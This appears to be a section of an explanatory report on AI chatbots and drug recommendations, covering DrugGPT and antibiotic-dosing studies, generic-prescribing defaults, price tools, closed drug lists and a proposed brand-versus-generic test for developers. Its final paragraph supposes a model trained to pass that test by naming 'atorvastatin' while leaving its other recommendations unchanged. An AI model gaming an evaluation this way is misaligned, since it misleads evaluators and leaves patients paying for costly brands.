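### Do look-ups improve answers about drugs?

The largest test is of DrugGPT, a system that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis*, built from three cooperating models. One works out what information a question calls for, another finds it in material from Drugs.com, the UK National Health Service and the research index PubMed, and the last writes an answer that shows its sources. The researchers compared it with general models on 11 sets of questions. These are four of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

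| Task | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | DrugGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 83.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Identifying adverse reactions | 60.2 | 66.4 | 83.7 |
| Effects with alcohol and in pregnancy | 46.5 | 52.0 | 91.8 |
| Whether two drugs interact | 62.8 | 68.1 | 97.1 |

DrugGPT beat Claude 3 Opus by 1.4 points on the licensing questions and by 29 points on drug interactions, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Look-ups seem to help most with facts that reference works list, which include price and availability. But DrugGPT also had specially designed prompts and extra tuning, so the look-ups may not account for its whole lead. The rival models are also now well out of date.

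DrugGPT did much less well at recommending drugs. It was given real conversations between patients and physicians and asked to list suitable medicines. About 48 per cent of the drugs it named were among the physician's recommendations, and it named about 35 per cent of the drugs the physician had recommended. The figures for GPT-4 were 19 and 11 per cent. Some of the mismatches may have been reasonable choices, because a physician's list isn't the only acceptable one.

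*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), a more recent but much smaller study, compared six commercial chatbots' advice on how to dose two antibiotics, cefepime and meropenem, in three invented patients with kidney failure. Six investigators put each case to each chatbot between July and September 2025, giving 18 first answers per chatbot. The researchers had agreed on the correct doses beforehand from the medical literature, and gave partial credit for the right daily total on a different schedule.

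OpenEvidence, the free chatbot for doctors, agreed with the literature 94.3 per cent of the time. Copilot, Claude and Perplexity each scored 69.3 per cent, ChatGPT 50 per cent and Gemini 27.9 per cent. OpenEvidence cited sources in every answer, and all the sources were real. It was also the most consistent when an investigator repeated a question, although its recommended daily dose varied by 50 per cent on average.

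OpenEvidence's lead depends heavily on which reference is used to score the answers. Against Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use, OpenEvidence scored 72.3 per cent and Copilot 69.3 per cent. A chatbot that specialises in the medical literature has an obvious advantage when its answers are scored against that literature. The experiment also compared whole products, rather than one product with and without look-up, so we can't tell from it how much of the advantage came from access to sources.

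Neither study tested brand choice or cost. A system can get every dose of cefepime right and still recommend the most expensive manufacturer's version.

### Changing the default

The best evidence on brand names comes from the software doctors use to write prescriptions. In a 2016 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Mitesh Patel and colleagues examined a change to this software across the University of Pennsylvania's health system. According to Penn Medicine, the software began to default to an equivalent generic whenever one existed. A doctor who wanted the brand had to tick a box labelled "dispense as written".

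Generic prescribing rose from 75 to 98 per cent after a health system changed the default options in its electronic health records. CHIBE's *Changing EHR Default Options Increases Generic Prescribing* (2016) describes the effect as immediate. The change covered the whole system, so none of its doctors kept the old defaults and could serve as a comparison group. Still, it is hard to think of anything else that could raise generic prescribing by 23 percentage points so quickly.

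Brand-name prescriptions fell from 25 to 2 per cent of the total, although doctors could still choose the brand with one click. Most of the earlier brand-name prescriptions must have come from habit, or from the way the software presented the drugs, more than from a firm preference for the brand.

A weaker version of the default, which changed only the list doctors saw and not the prescription itself, had done much less. In that earlier study by Patel's group, doctors who searched for a brand saw only generic versions in the results. According to the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, generic prescribing rose by 10.5 percentage points for beta blockers and 4 points for statins, relative to clinics that kept the old display. The 2.1-point rise for proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, could have been due to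 chance.

The equivalent for a chatbot would be to answer with the ingredient name unless the user asks for a brand or has a medical reason for one. The reply might read "atorvastatin (also sold as Lipitor); any generic version will do". Patients would still learn the familiar name, and they wouldn't need to know beforehand that a cheaper version exists.

Defaults can also reduce differences between patients, because they apply whether or not a patient or doctor thinks to ask. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* examined a switch to 90-day supplies as the default for statins. The share of prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7 to 91.7 per cent. Before the change, Black and Hispanic patients, Medicaid patients and people in poorer areas were less likely to get the longer supply. Afterwards, the gaps closed for every group except Hispanic patients,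 whose gap with white patients shrank from 19.9 to 6.9 percentage points.

A chatbot's default would probably have a weaker effect than Penn's, because Penn's prescribing software produced an order, while a chatbot produces text that a patient may ignore or misremember. A system prompt is also less reliable than a program that fills in a form. The savings would be smaller in the United States than in England because American pharmacists often substitute generics for prescribed brands.

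### Showing the price to the prescriber

In *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates*, Ying, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) analysed a randomised trial at NYU Langone Health in New York. Doctors in 97 practices had a tool that showed what a drug would cost the patient and suggested up to three cheaper alternatives, while doctors in 101 other practices did not. An earlier report on the trial found that the tool reduced what patients paid.

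In the new analysis, patients collected their medicines at about the same rate with the tool (55 per cent) as without it (54 per cent). In the most expensive quarter of drug classes, however, the rates were 49 per cent with the tool and 33 per cent without it, a difference of 14.5 percentage points after adjustment (95 per cent interval 8.4 to 20.6). The gain was largest in the poorest areas. The researchers chose this outcome after the trial had ended, and the expensive classes accounted for only 1,814 of the 38,289 prescriptions analysed, so the result needs repeating.

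The study excluded two-thirds of all the prescriptions doctors wrote because there was no cheaper alternative to suggest, probably in part because NYU's software already defaulted to generics. It excluded another 22 per cent because the software couldn't connect the patient to any price data. A chatbot would have the same gap in price data, and a larger one if it didn't know the patient's insurer.

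An AI system can also do the price comparison itself. Li, Lai and Zhang built EcoRxAgent, which takes a doctor's prescription, retrieves possible substitutes, checks combinations of them for safety and then compares costs. Across two groups totalling 1,559 prescriptions, it reduced medication costs by 14.4 to 40.1 per cent. Some saving was guaranteed, because the system outputs only prescriptions that cost less than the original. The researchers judged the substitutes no worse than the originals, but they compared prescriptions and did not follow patients who took the medicines. EcoRxAgent can also switch to a different active ingredient, which carries medical risks that a change from Lipitor to generic atorvastatin does not.

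### Closed lists

A stricter remedy lets the AI choose only from a list that people have approved. Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions for a fixed list of common medicines. Physicians were warning of risks to patients by January 2026, according to a headline on Fortune's *Prescriptions* page.

The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* argues that current evidence may support supervised use of AI in selected settings but doesn't justify autonomous prescribing. It recommends that pharmacists oversee these systems and that hospitals test them locally.

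A closed list would stop a model from recommending withdrawn products or expensive brands, as long as the list excludes them. It also makes the people who write the list responsible for the choice of products. If a list of acne treatments included a costly branded cream but not its generic, even an impartial model would prescribe the brand. Physicians who review the prescriptions for safety might approve it hundreds of times because it would be medically sound. The list therefore needs a separate price review, and the people who write it should disclose any payments from drug companies.

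A model limited to a list of drugs can still choose badly from it. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps pharmacy customers choose an emergency contraceptive pill from a fixed set. The chatbot compares the customer's allergies, illnesses and other medicines with a database and keeps the pills that are safe. When the customer's words didn't clearly match one database entry, it sometimes took the first of several matches, used no term or searched for the customer's original wording. A wrong match could leave an unsuitable pill on the list or remove a suitable one. The design calls for a follow-up question when several terms match.

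### A test that developers could repeat

None of these studies shows how much a remedy would change a chatbot's choice between Lipitor and generic atorvastatin. Developers could test this with a fairly small experiment and repeat it whenever they release a new model.

Researchers would start with a random sample of ingredients sold as at least one brand and one interchangeable generic. The number of ingredients matters more than the number of invented patients. With 300 ingredients, the margin of error on the share of brand names would be less than 6 percentage points, even if a model always gave the same answer for each ingredient. Every case would name the ingredient, as in the simulated-patient study.

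Each model would then answer in four conditions:

| | No prices supplied | Current price list supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer ("My doctor suggested atorvastatin. What should I get?") | How often a brand comes up unprompted | Whether prices alone lead the model to the cheaper option |
| Forced choice ("Name one product") | How strongly the model favours a brand when it must name a product | Whether that preference survives when the cost is visible |

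The price list should be dated and include every equivalent product, in an order that changes with each trial. In an open-ended answer, "any generic atorvastatin" would count as complete.

The cases should come from several types of user, such as a patient who doesn't mention money, a patient who is struggling to pay and a doctor. Developers should publish the results for each type separately, since an average could hide a model that offers generics to doctors and brands to patients. With five repeats, the whole test would need

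300 ingredients × 3 users × 4 conditions × 5 repeats = 18,000 answers per model,

or about a tenth of what each model probably produced for the simulated-patient study. To test a remedy, developers would run the same cases with and without it, using the finished chatbot as well as the bare model.

Product concentration shouldn't be the main score, for the reasons already given. The percentage of recommendations that are for brand-name drugs is a better measure, but it can still mislead. If a model recommended generic atorvastatin 80 mg four times out of five and Lipitor once, its brand share would be 20 per cent, yet its recommendations would average $3.73 a tablet, about 62 times the price of the generic. Developers should also publish the extra cost over the cheapest equivalent and the share of recommended products that nobody can buy.

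The last part is a comparison with local prescribing. The *NEJM AI* study, which Xi (2026) summarised in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, has already priced two sets of answers to the same 200 cases, covering tests and referrals. For drug products, American researchers could compare the models' answers with doctors' prescriptions for the same cases, while English researchers could start from the health service's published prescribing data. A model that names brands more often than local doctors do would raise costs if doctors followed it. A model that matches local doctors could still be wasteful if they favour brands themselves.

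Developers should also keep some of the ingredients secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise a company could train its model to output "atorvastatin" on the test without changing its other recommendations.
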